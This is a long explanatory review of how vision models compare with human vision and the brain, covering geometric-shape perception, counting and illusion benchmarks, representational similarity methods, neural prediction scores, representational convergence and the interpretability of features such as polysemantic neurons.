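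People quickly notice right angles, parallel sides and symmetry. Earlier convolutional networks matched how other primates see quadrilaterals, but did not match the human sensitivity to these regularities. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, repeated the comparison with newer networks and added two harder tests.

The first used data from 330 people who had looked for the odd one out among nine quadrilaterals. The other eight were the same shape in different sizes and orientations. For each pair of shapes, the researchers measured how different they looked to people:

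dissimilarity = average success rate / average response time.

A network's dissimilarity for two shapes was the distance between its vectors for them. The best networks' distances correlated with the human values at almost 0.9. A symbolic model, which lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides and counts how many differ, reached 0.68. Combining the symbolic model with DINOv3, one of the best networks, did not improve the prediction. The networks still fell short of the 0.99 correlation between the values from two halves of the human participants.

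The second test used 68 figures drawn by short computer programs. In the human experiment, 125 people memorised a figure and then picked it out from six. Pajot and colleagues estimated how hard each choice should be for a network:

difficulty = Σ 1 / distance(target, distractor),

where the sum runs over the five wrong options. A distractor that the network represents as very similar to the target adds a lot to the difficulty, and a very different one adds almost nothing. For the best network, a small version of DINOv3, this number had a correlation of 0.54 with people's response times, after a correction for brightness. Adding the length of the shortest program that could draw the figure raised the correlation to 0.71. People therefore seem to be sensitive to how a figure is built up, in a way that the network's distances don't capture. Pajot and colleagues suggest that this may be because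 people can draw and these networks can't.

In the third test, networks had to match photographs, line drawings and cartoons of the same 24 things. The cartoons consisted of a few lines, ellipses, triangles and rectangles. Each network ranked the possible matches by distance. The best network placed the correct match at position 2.2 on average, compared with 12.5 for random ranking. Pajot and colleagues assigned people a score of 1 without having them do the ranking, because the cartoons had been chosen for being easy to name.

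The amount of training data best predicted human-like results in the first two tests. On quadrilaterals, every network trained on LAION-2B's two billion images beat the symbolic model, while those trained on the standard ImageNet photographs did worse than it. In the third test, the training method mattered more, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the amount of data because the two tended to go together. Very large collections probably also contain geometric figures, perhaps some close to the test figures. The scores are also slightly inflated because the researchers used whichever layer of each network matched people best.

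### Counting, tracing and line crossings

Chatbots that could answer difficult questions about pictures used to fail on very simple figures. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes BlindTest, a set of tests from 2024 in which models had to count how many times two lines crossed, name a circled letter, follow a coloured path and say whether two circles overlapped. In more recent tests, current models do some tasks of this kind well and others badly.

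*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, and tested eight models on them in November 2026. A model got credit for a question if any of its three attempts was right. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested models and 30 people on generated puzzles, including counting the cubes in a partly hidden tower. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave models and three people the same 17 visual tasks, with five questions each. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) included FSC-147, a collection of photographs crowded with similar objects, to test counting.

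| Test | Task | Best model tested | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Following lines | GPT-6 Astra | 84.0% | All correct, by selection |
| Su and colleagues | Recognising mirrored patterns | GPT-6 Astra | 79.7% | All correct, by selection |
| Su and colleagues | Counting | GPT-6 Astra | 27.5% | All correct, by selection |
| *Give the Model a Finger* | Counting in crowded photographs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | – |
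| Lin | Counting partly hidden cubes | GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 68.8% |
| *An Exam for Active Observers* | 17 visual tasks | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% |

GPT-6 Astra's counting score of 27.5% comes from questions selected to be hard for models, because Su and colleagues removed those that models already answered reliably. The score therefore does not mean that GPT-6 Astra miscounts almost three-quarters of the things people show it. One question required counting the rings that had exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The correct answer was 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, counted the dots in simple arrays correctly 96% of the time, but in crowded pictures it was wrong by about three objects on average.

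Models still struggled with line crossings in mid-2026. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, none of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, correctly answered any of the five questions about the sequence of line crossings, while all three people tested answered every one correctly. Five questions are too few to give a precise failure rate, and a newer model might do better.

### Seeing, reporting and recalling

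A model can answer wrongly because its representation of the picture lacks the necessary information (a failure to see), or because the information is there but isn't reflected in the answer (a failure to report). Researchers can tell these apart by training a small classifier on the image encoder's output while leaving the encoder unchanged. If the classifier succeeds where the full model fails, the encoder's output contains the information.

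*Readout Blindness* (2026) did this for spatial direction, such as whether one object is to the left or right of another. BLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, was right about 51% of the time on one set of photographs, roughly what guessing would give. Separate readouts from unchanged encoders reached about 87%. This suggests that the encoders capture direction but the full model fails to report it. The result doesn't show that the full model could easily use this information, because the readouts were trained only to detect direction.

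Models can also base an answer on expectations from language. Su and colleagues showed models a comic with the nonsense word "cirto" in a jagged speech bubble. GPT-6 Astra and three other models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the encoders missed the order of the letters or the language model corrected it. Experimenters can find questions that need no picture by asking them without showing it, as Kang and colleagues did.

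Explanations of famous illusions are all over the web, so a model can say that the lines in a Müller-Lyer figure are equal without comparing them. Researchers can detect this by changing the figure so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) compared how much accuracy fell on altered illusions and on altered control pictures, and found that several leading models of 2025, especially GPT-5, relied heavily on memory.

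Watanabe's experiment, published in November 2026, had more favourable results for newer models. It used new drawings of 25 illusions, versions with the misleading elements reversed, and control versions without them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 460,800 answers, some after reasoning and some without. When Watanabe asked about the physical facts, such as which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. On control pictures with a real difference of 10%, it picked the larger side at least 99% of the time.

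But when Watanabe asked which line *looked* longer, the models usually gave the illusory answer, even after being told that the lines were equal. To check whether the picture caused this, Watanabe counted only answers that named a side and calculated

D = answers for the illusory side / all answers for a side.

Reversing the fins makes the other line look longer to people. A model that always said "top" would therefore be right about the illusion in half the pictures and have a D of 0.5. When Sonnet could reason first and had been told the truth, its D averaged 0.85. Its D for the Müller-Lyer figure was 1.00, so it must have used the direction of the fins, not just recognised the figure.

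Other answers came from recognising the figure. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see a triangle between three discs with wedges cut out. When the wedges face outwards, people see no triangle, but the models reported one 90% to 100% of the time. They also described control versions of two motion illusions as moving.

Sonnet's answers therefore depend on the details of the figure for some illusions and repeat the usual answer for others. Even a D of 1.00 doesn't show that one line looks longer to the model as it does to a person. Watanabe acknowledges that the model may have learned how people describe such figures, including which way the fins have to point.

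### Charts for machine readers

Charts are designed around human vision. Experiments show, for example, that people read values more accurately from positions on a common scale than from areas or shades. *Toward a Machine Bertin*, named after the cartographer Jacques Bertin, calls for similar experiments on machines. It argues that machines differ from people qualitatively, not just in being less accurate.

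Some of the paper's evidence suggests that the difference is more than one of degree. If it were only one of degree, models would mostly fail on the charts people find hard, and the difference would disappear as models improved. GPT-4 understood trends in charts but had trouble reading single values, which people usually find easy. In another study, all eight models tested made reliably different patterns of errors from people. The silhouette results also support the paper's claim, because many models that are more accurate than people still make different errors.

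However, most of the paper's evidence about charts comes from models of the GPT-4 generation. GPT-6 Astra answered 79% of the chart questions in HumanSightBench within three attempts, even though Su and colleagues had removed the questions that models found easy. Four models also matched the human pattern of errors on silhouettes, so a difference in kind between current models and people need not be permanent or apply to every model.

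Different models from the same company varied widely in how well they agreed with people about colours, so a palette that suits one may not suit the next. This makes a single set of design rules for machines less promising. *Toward a Machine Bertin* accepts that machine vision changes quickly and treats this as a further reason to look for new principles. The rapid change is a good reason to test charts on the model that will read them, but it also means the results may soon be out of date.

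A machine often doesn't need a chart, because it can read the numbers directly. But according to the paper, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 analysed data more precisely when they received a scatterplot along with the numbers. To find out whether machines need different charts from people, researchers would have to show current models and people the same data in several designs and see whether the same one works best for both.

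## Comparing internal representations with human judgements and brain activity

A person and a network can both label a tabby "cat" even if one sees it as more like a fox and the other as more like a cushion. This difference doesn't show in the label, but it would matter if each then had to learn the category "animal" from that one picture. To find such differences, researchers compare representations as well as answers. They can't match a network's units to a brain's neurons one by one, because nobody knows which unit should correspond to which neuron. Several methods avoid this problem, and a high score means something different in each.

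### Tables of distances

Representational similarity is the extent to which two systems agree on which images are alike. Researchers usually measure it with representational similarity analysis (RSA). Suppose the images show a cat, a fox and a cushion. A researcher asks a person to rate how different the images in each pair are, from 0 to 10. For a network, the researcher takes the vectors that one layer produces for the three images and calculates the distance between each pair.

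| Pair | Person | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and fox | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fox and cushion | 8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cat and cushion | 9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The researcher then ranks the pairs in each column and correlates the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two columns. Network A agrees with the person that the cat and the fox are most alike but reverses the other two pairs. Its Σd² is 2, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Network B puts the cat closest to the cushion, and its correlation with the person is −0.5. Ranks are useful here because ratings and network distances have different scales, as Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, point out.

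A real study needs far more than three pairs, and 1,854 pictures give about 1.7 million. The same procedure works for brains, where the table holds distances between patterns of activity. A high correlation means that two systems order the pairs similarly, but it doesn't show why. Both might separate animals from furniture, one by registering that animals are alive and the other by detecting fur.

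### Odd-one-out choices

Another way to measure similarity is to show people three pictures and ask which doesn't belong. In an example from the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way humans do?*, the pictures show a guitar, an elephant and a chair. Someone who rejects the elephant has judged the guitar and the chair to be the most similar pair. If a violin replaced the elephant, the same person would probably reject the chair. The similarity of two objects is the share of trials, over many triplets, in which people keep them together.

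A network can do the task without being trained for it. The researcher takes the dot product of the vectors for each pair of pictures, finds the pair with the largest result, and counts the remaining picture as the network's choice. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. Because people disagree with one another, even an ideal model could match only about 67% of choices in THINGS, the most widely used collection of these judgements.

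Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used this task to find out what the choices depend on. They had 4.7 million human judgements of 1,854 objects. For comparison, they generated 20 million choices from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained with ImageNet labels, using 24,102 photographs of the same objects. They then gave every object a score of zero or more on each of a small number of dimensions, and adjusted the scores until they predicted the choices. In models of this kind, the similarity of objects i and j is

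s(i, j) = Σ w(i, m) · w(j, m),

where w(i, m) is object i's score on dimension m. The probability of keeping i and j together, when the third object is k, is

exp s(i, j) / (exp s(i, j) + exp s(i, k) + exp s(j, k)).

Mahner and colleagues fitted the human and network choices separately, which gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. Two experts rated each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic. VGG-16 and four other networks had many more visual and mixed dimensions. The difference was larger when the researchers counted only the dimension that mattered most for each choice. In many triplets, the person and the network made the same choice because of different dimensions.

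The two tables of similarities had a correlation of 0.55, and some network dimensions looked like close counterparts of human ones, with the best match at 0.80. But some animals scored low on VGG-16's animal dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. Mahner and colleagues had already checked what the network's dimensions responded to by mapping the relevant parts of pictures, generating new pictures and altering existing ones. All three checks had suggested that the labels were accurate. The mismatch showed up only in the comparison with people.

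People's preference for meaning may not come from vision itself. Someone deciding whether an elephant belongs with a guitar can use anything they know about elephants. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the human visual system may also rely mainly on visual properties for basic recognition, and that knowledge may affect similarity judgements later. If so, VGG-16 could be a reasonable model of recognition but a poor model of how people judge similarity.

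### Training networks on human judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues argued that networks represent broad relations between categories badly, and tried to add the missing structure. In one vision transformer, for example, lizards were close to some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background, but not to other animals.

Millions of human judgements are still too few to retrain a large network, so the researchers first made a model that could stand in for people. They took the image encoder of a SigLIP model and learned one linear adjustment to its vectors,

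x′ = Wx + b,

that made them predict human odd-one-out choices, including how uncertain people were about each. The adjusted model, called the teacher, matched 61.7% of choices it had not trained on. The researchers used it to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters, then drew triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability p for every pair. Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities by minimising

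Σ p log(p / q),

where q is the student's probability for the same pair. A penalty kept each student's weights near their old values, so that it would not lose what it already knew.

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people to test the student networks. The table shows how often the networks matched the majority choice, and how often one person matched the majority of the others.

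| Triplets | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two pictures from one category, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

A network can score above the human figure because individual people don't always agree with the majority. The largest gains came on broad categories, which is partly to be expected, since most training triplets consisted of two related pictures and an unrelated one. The student networks also became uncertain about the same broad comparisons as people. The correlation between their uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

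The students improved on engineering tests too. With one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection, and DINOv2's accuracy on a collection of pet photographs rose 2.7-fold. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, every network's accuracy rose, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The students also improved when the test pictures showed kinds of a category that were missing from the training pictures, such as new breeds.

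Blurring had made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like but reduced its accuracy, whereas this training made the network both more human-like and more accurate. These results are compatible because blurring removed information that the network could use, while the new training reorganised information that it already had. A lizard represented near other animals is a better single example of "animal" than one represented near fruit. For a task with categories that people don't use, the same reorganisation might help less or even reduce performance.

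It is less clear how much of the engineering gain came from the human judgements, because the teacher was already a strong model before it learned from them, and a student could have benefited from imitating it anyway. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an aligned network with an unaligned one on pictures where the two disagreed, and every participant agreed more with the aligned one. This shows that the human judgements made the network more human-like, but it doesn't show that they made it more accurate.

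Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that human judgements contain flaws a technical system may not need to reproduce, and that people in different cultures may judge similarity differently. Their models ignore context, although when people compare three pictures, the third can change which features of the other two matter. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that taking context into account brings models' judgements closer to people's.

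### Predicting brain responses

To compare a network with a brain, researchers often use regression. They show a monkey or a person many images, record the responses, and give the same images to a network. For each neuron, they then look for a weighted sum of network features that reproduces its responses:

predicted response = b + Σ wₖfₖ,

where fₖ is the value of feature k for the image. They fit the weights on some images and test them on others. The score is the share of the variance in the neuron's responses that the predictions explain:

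R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)².

Suppose a neuron fires 10, 20 and 60 times a second for the cushion, the fox and the cat, and the model predicts 20, 20 and 50. The squared errors add up to 200, and the squared deviations of the observed rates from their mean add up to 1,400, so R² is 1 − 200/1,400, or about 0.86.

A high score means that a simple formula can predict the neuron's response from the network's features. The regression can give any feature a weight of zero, so the network may also contain many features that have no counterpart in the brain. It may also have learned something that is only correlated with what the neuron responds to. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues make this point as part of a general objection to prediction scores.

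Early results suggested that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by building better classifiers. A 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues, cited in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), found that networks optimised for recognition predicted responses in the higher visual cortex. The details of the design seemed to matter little. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* reports that networks with varied designs matched the human inferior temporal cortex about equally well once trained and fitted to the brain data.

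The relationship then broke down. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) recalls that the neuroscientist James DiCarlo remarked around 2018 that newer networks seemed to be getting worse as models of the brain. Linsley and colleagues later reported such a decline for the inferior temporal cortex, where early networks had done well, in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023). Mineault puts the start of that decline at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Gokce and Schrimpf found that more training data kept improving networks' agreement with primate behaviour but stopped improving their prediction of neural activity. Networks still explain only about half of the variance in the inferior temporal cortex, much as they did ten years ago.

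The most accurate networks may use parts of the picture that people don't. Serre (2025), in *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, describes a game in which players paint over the parts of a photograph that would best help somebody else recognise it. In the first version, about 12,000 players produced half a million maps of these parts. They tended to choose an animal's eyes, nose and mouth, or a vehicle's wheels and front grille. Other people, shown an image briefly, could recognise the object from 1% to 4% of the pixels if those pixels came from the most popular areas. They needed at least ten times as many when the pixels were chosen at random.

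For networks, Serre calculated how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score for the correct class. These maps were more scattered than the human ones and covered more of the background, and Serre thinks the mismatch increases as networks get larger. The two kinds of map measure slightly different things, because players choose what would help someone else, while a network's map shows which pixels most affect its own answer. Still, the experiment with brief presentations confirms that people can use the parts the players chose.

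### What the prediction scores leave out

Even the half of the variance that networks explain may have little to do with recognising whole objects. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes the match between networks and human visual processing to texture. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues provided earlier evidence for this in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024). They recorded electrical activity at the scalps of 57 people who viewed natural images, objects without their backgrounds, and synthetic textures made from the natural images. A synthetic texture keeps a picture's local patterns, such as a cat's fur, but loses the arrangement that makes the cat recognisable.

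Network features from these textures predicted people's responses as well as features from the original images did, so a network that ignored how an object's parts are arranged could have had the same score. But scalp recordings blend the activity of many neurons and might miss a response to overall form that electrodes inside the brain would detect.

*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the networks that best predict brain activity also represent textures in the most human-like way, as one might expect if texture accounts for the match. As the title indicates, the texture representations of the varied set of networks it examined did not line up well with human perception. A network's features can evidently help predict brain responses to textures without capturing how textures look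 to people.

Regression also hides features that only the network has. To find them, Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, reversed the procedure, using neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex to predict a network's units. According to InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026), the images comprised 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic pictures of ten objects, plus 300 stylised versions. Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons predicted poorly.

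Recordings cover only a small sample of a brain's neurons, but this is unlikely to explain why the networks were hard to predict from the brain, because the asymmetry did not appear when the researchers used one brain to predict another. Adversarially trained networks were easier to predict from the brain than ordinary ones, so the hard-to-predict units may respond to the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described.

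These extra features are compatible with a common core. Chen and Bonner, in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks with different designs and training tasks. The dimensions that recurred across networks were also the ones shared with the human brain. Mineault points out that their method gives most weight to dimensions along which images vary a lot. A network can share those with the brain and still have many others of its own that each contribute little variance.

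A better test of a network may be to use it to control neurons, not only to predict their responses. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes models that predicted responses about equally well but differed when used for control. Researchers used each model to generate series of images intended to drive a neuron in a monkey through 11 levels of firing, some far beyond its responses to natural images.

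### Monkeys and the role of language

People differ from VGG-16 in having a brain, a language and a culture. Monkeys help to separate the effects of these differences, because they have a visual system much like ours but no human language. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) explains how a new case can reveal which rule an animal has learned. Suppose a monkey learns to put a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule might be "bird versus fish", "pink versus grey" or "flies versus swims". If the monkey then puts a penguin with the flamingo, it isn't sorting by whether the animals fly or swim.

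Monkeys extended many rules correctly to new pictures, including the distinction between animate and inanimate things, but failed with rules that depend on human culture. Their behaviour was closer to that of networks trained on images alone than to that of people. A gap between people and an image-only network is therefore not always a gap between biological and artificial vision. Setting this result beside findings from earlier sections gives a rough way to sort the differences:

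| Test | People | Other primates | Networks | Where the divide falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which single pictures are hard | Agree with macaques | Agree with people | Earlier convolutional networks differ from both | Primates and networks |
| Apparent position after motion | Shifts | Shifts in macaque brain activity | Hardly shifts | Primates and networks |
| Regular quadrilaterals | Very sensitive to regularity | Less sensitive | Earlier networks resemble other primates | People and the rest |
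| Culturally defined categories | Extend the rule | Fail to extend it | Image-only networks are closer to monkeys | People and the rest |

The last two rows don't prove that language is responsible. Monkeys also lack other human experiences, such as cooking, schooling and drawing, and people without much language might still learn some cultural categories by using the objects. For quadrilaterals, networks trained on much larger image collections came close to human judgements, including networks trained only on images. Language is therefore not necessary for a network to resemble people in at least this respect, though people may acquire their own sensitivity to these shapes differently.

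In the study by Mahner and colleagues, CLIP, which was trained with text, relied less on visual properties than other networks did, but still more than people did. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the odd-one-out judgements of two vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both did about as well as the better image encoders, or slightly better, but did worse than the networks trained towards human judgements. Text seems to supply part of the human structure, but it did not supply all of it in these older models.

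HealthCapital reports a study by Adrien Doerig and colleagues in which language models could predict how the human brain responds to pictures. Language models work from text, so the higher visual areas must respond to things that text can describe. This doesn't show that language shaped those areas, because a caption such as "a dog chasing a ball" names objects and a relation that a visual system might register without words. Repeating the comparison on macaque recordings, with the same pictures and captions, would help to settle this. If a language model predicted the monkeys' responses equally well, language could hardly explain the result in humans.

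### Whether capable models converge

Huh and colleagues make a much broader claim about similarity, which they call the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that as networks become more capable, the networks' representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They reason that photographs and sentences both record the same world, and that a network has fewer ways to represent that world when it must do many tasks on varied data. They extend the idea to the brain, which faces similar tasks and data. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) also describes how different people's brains and artificial networks arrive at similar representations through common stages.

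To compare a vision network with a language model, researchers give the vision network photographs and the language model the matching captions. One measure, called mutual nearest neighbours, is based on how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. If the ten photographs nearest to a photograph of a tabby and the ten captions nearest to its caption have three items in common, the overlap is 0.3. The score is the average overlap across all items. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare all the similarities at once, as representational similarity analysis (RSA) does. Both kinds of score have risen as models have become more capable.

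*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the rise was an artefact of model size. Larger models have longer vectors, and some global measures give unrelated sets of long vectors a positive score by chance. For CKA, the chance score grows roughly with d/n, where d is the length of the vectors and n is the number of items. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. More layers therefore give more chances of a high score, from 144 for two 12-layer models to 2,304 for two 48-layer models. Neighbour overlap is much less sensitive to vector length. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for vectors of any length.

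Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each photograph had the wrong one. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and found the score τ that shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score. If s is 0.60 and shuffled captions often give 0.50, the calibrated score is only 0.20.

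They then repeated the comparison by Huh and colleagues with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and lowered it for another global measure from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their representations matched those of the vision models more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between individual things.

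This is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, because models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. Two models might both put tabbies near other cats and carp near other fish, yet one might place cats closer to fish and the other might place them closer to cushions. Muttenthaler and colleagues had found the largest mismatch between models and people in these broad relations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible criteria for agreement in an ordered structure, with the claim by Huh and colleagues at the top and neighbour overlap, which they used as evidence for it, near the bottom.

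The evidence is less favourable to convergence between networks and the brain. Mineault observes that if the Platonic hypothesis were exactly true of the brain, neuroscientists could simply wait for engineers to build better networks. The plateau in neural prediction and the network units that cannot be predicted from neural activity both count against its being exactly true. Metamers count against full convergence among the networks, since many made for one network were unrecognisable to others.

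Convergence also leaves open what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature activates for cats and for small foxes at dusk. It might represent cats and sometimes activate for foxes by mistake, or it might correctly represent "cat or small fox at dusk". Measuring how its activity varies with images can't show which is right. Finding the same feature in a hundred networks doesn't help either, because all of them may have picked up the same accidental pattern. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses the representation in a task.

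Even when networks agree, people may not understand what they agree on. If two models place the same ten photographs nearest to the tabby, a person still has to work out what those photographs have in common. Sometimes the answer will be obvious, such as stripes. But Ilyas and colleagues found that five different network designs could all learn from perturbations that looked like noise to people. Models that share such patterns could agree about a photograph's neighbours for reasons that nobody would discover by looking at the photographs.

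## Whether people can recognise the features inside vision models

To find out which features a model uses, researchers try to work out what its individual units, or combinations of units, respond to. Someone has to turn a list of numbers into a description such as "whiskers", and the common methods differ in when they introduce human concepts.

### Methods for looking inside

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from human concepts. People first outline each concept on a fixed list, pixel by pixel, in a set of photographs. The researcher then marks the pixels where a unit is most active and measures how well they match each outline:

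overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region.

If a unit is active on 100 pixels, the outlined cat covers 120, and the two regions share 80, the overlap is 80/140, or about 0.57. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if their overlap passes a threshold. Bau and colleagues scored every convolutional unit in four networks this way and ranked the networks by their number of detectors. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) object in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the list of outlined concepts limits what the method can find. A unit that responds to the gap between a cat's ears would not count as a detector if nobody had outlined such gaps, even if people could recognise the feature at once.

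Feature visualisation needs no list. The researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a unit's response, leaving the network's weights alone. With no other constraint, the search usually ends in fine static that means nothing to people, much like an adversarial perturbation. Researchers therefore maximise something like

a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the unit's response to image x, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They may also blur or shift the image between steps, or search only among pictures that an image generator can produce. Human expectations about what pictures look like therefore shape the result before anyone tries to name it. In a network trained on handwritten digits, according to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, this kind of search suggested that early units select lines and curves in particular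 positions, while late units respond to whole digits.

A simpler method is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones that activate a unit most strongly. Nobody has to decide what a natural image looks like, but people still choose the collection and guess what the top photographs share. Knowing where in each photograph the unit is active also helps, but in a transformer the vector for one patch can contain information from all the others, so the active patch may not be the part of the picture that matters. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that top-activating images can mislead for features spread over the picture in this way.

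Sparse autoencoders look for combinations of units. If h is the model's activity for an image or patch, the autoencoder computes

z = max(0, W(h − b)) and ĥ = Vz + c,

where z is a long list of feature values and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from them. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ|z|.

The second term favours descriptions in which most features are zero. Training uses no human labels, and people name the features only afterwards. But the researcher chooses λ and the number of features, and people also find descriptions with few active features easiest to read.

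These features can be useful whether or not they have names. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports competitive results from using them to classify images unlike those in the training data. It also describes using features from image generators to steer what the generators produced.

### Curves, cats and cars

Curve detectors are among the easiest features for people to recognise. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) describes how image networks build them from edge detectors, and compares the curve detectors with neurons in the visual cortex. An arc's edge turns gradually, so a unit can detect the arc by adding up the responses of edge detectors at a sequence of angles and positions. Other units in the same layer respond to the same curve at other orientations. Anyone can test this description by rotating the curve, which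 should shift the response from one unit to the next.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, a much-studied convolutional network. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors for orientations that no single unit seemed to cover.

InceptionV1 also contains the best-known example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. This unit responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* uses it to illustrate why the activity of one neuron can mean different things in different contexts. The two triggers might share a property, and *What are polysemantic neurons* considers whether that property is sleekness, in which case the unit should also respond to snakes and ferrets. But when researchers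 generated many images that excited units like this one, they found only cats and cars.

That result counts against sleekness, but cats' faces and cars' fronts might share some other property. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped to develop the study of single neurons at OpenAI, proposed that the unit responds to a V shape that appears in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). A direct test would be to show the unit plain Vs, then cats and cars with the V painted out.

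Researchers can also edit images to check that each trigger drives a unit's response. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes replacing patches of images with ones that matched a unit's triggers. These raised the unit's response more than random patches, non-matching patches or patches in shuffled positions did. This test can't settle whether the triggers are related, because a patch showing a cat's face would also contain the V.

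### Whether most neurons have one job

The cat-and-car unit helped persuade researchers that they could not study neurons directly. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, as the superposition account holds, a single neuron will often mix unrelated things, and something like a sparse autoencoder has to separate them first. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that this was a misreading, though he presents the argument as a working hypothesis. The essay became famous for its claims about language models. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in one such model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job.

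When Cammarata and others first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has since retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. The essay's explanation is that faults in the old design made the late layers overflow, and weak tools for inspecting them made the neurons seem even harder to interpret.

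Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general where a large one has neurons for many kinds of car. The small versions did not have more neurons that mixed unrelated features, as would be expected if lack of space forces such features to share neurons.

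Three studies from November 2026 examined related claims, but only in language models:

| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* | Whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once | It did so in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
| Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with Cammarata as a co-author | Whether people can describe neurons briefly and predict their activity | They describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable |
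| inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* | How many neurons 23 open models need for each token | Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number |

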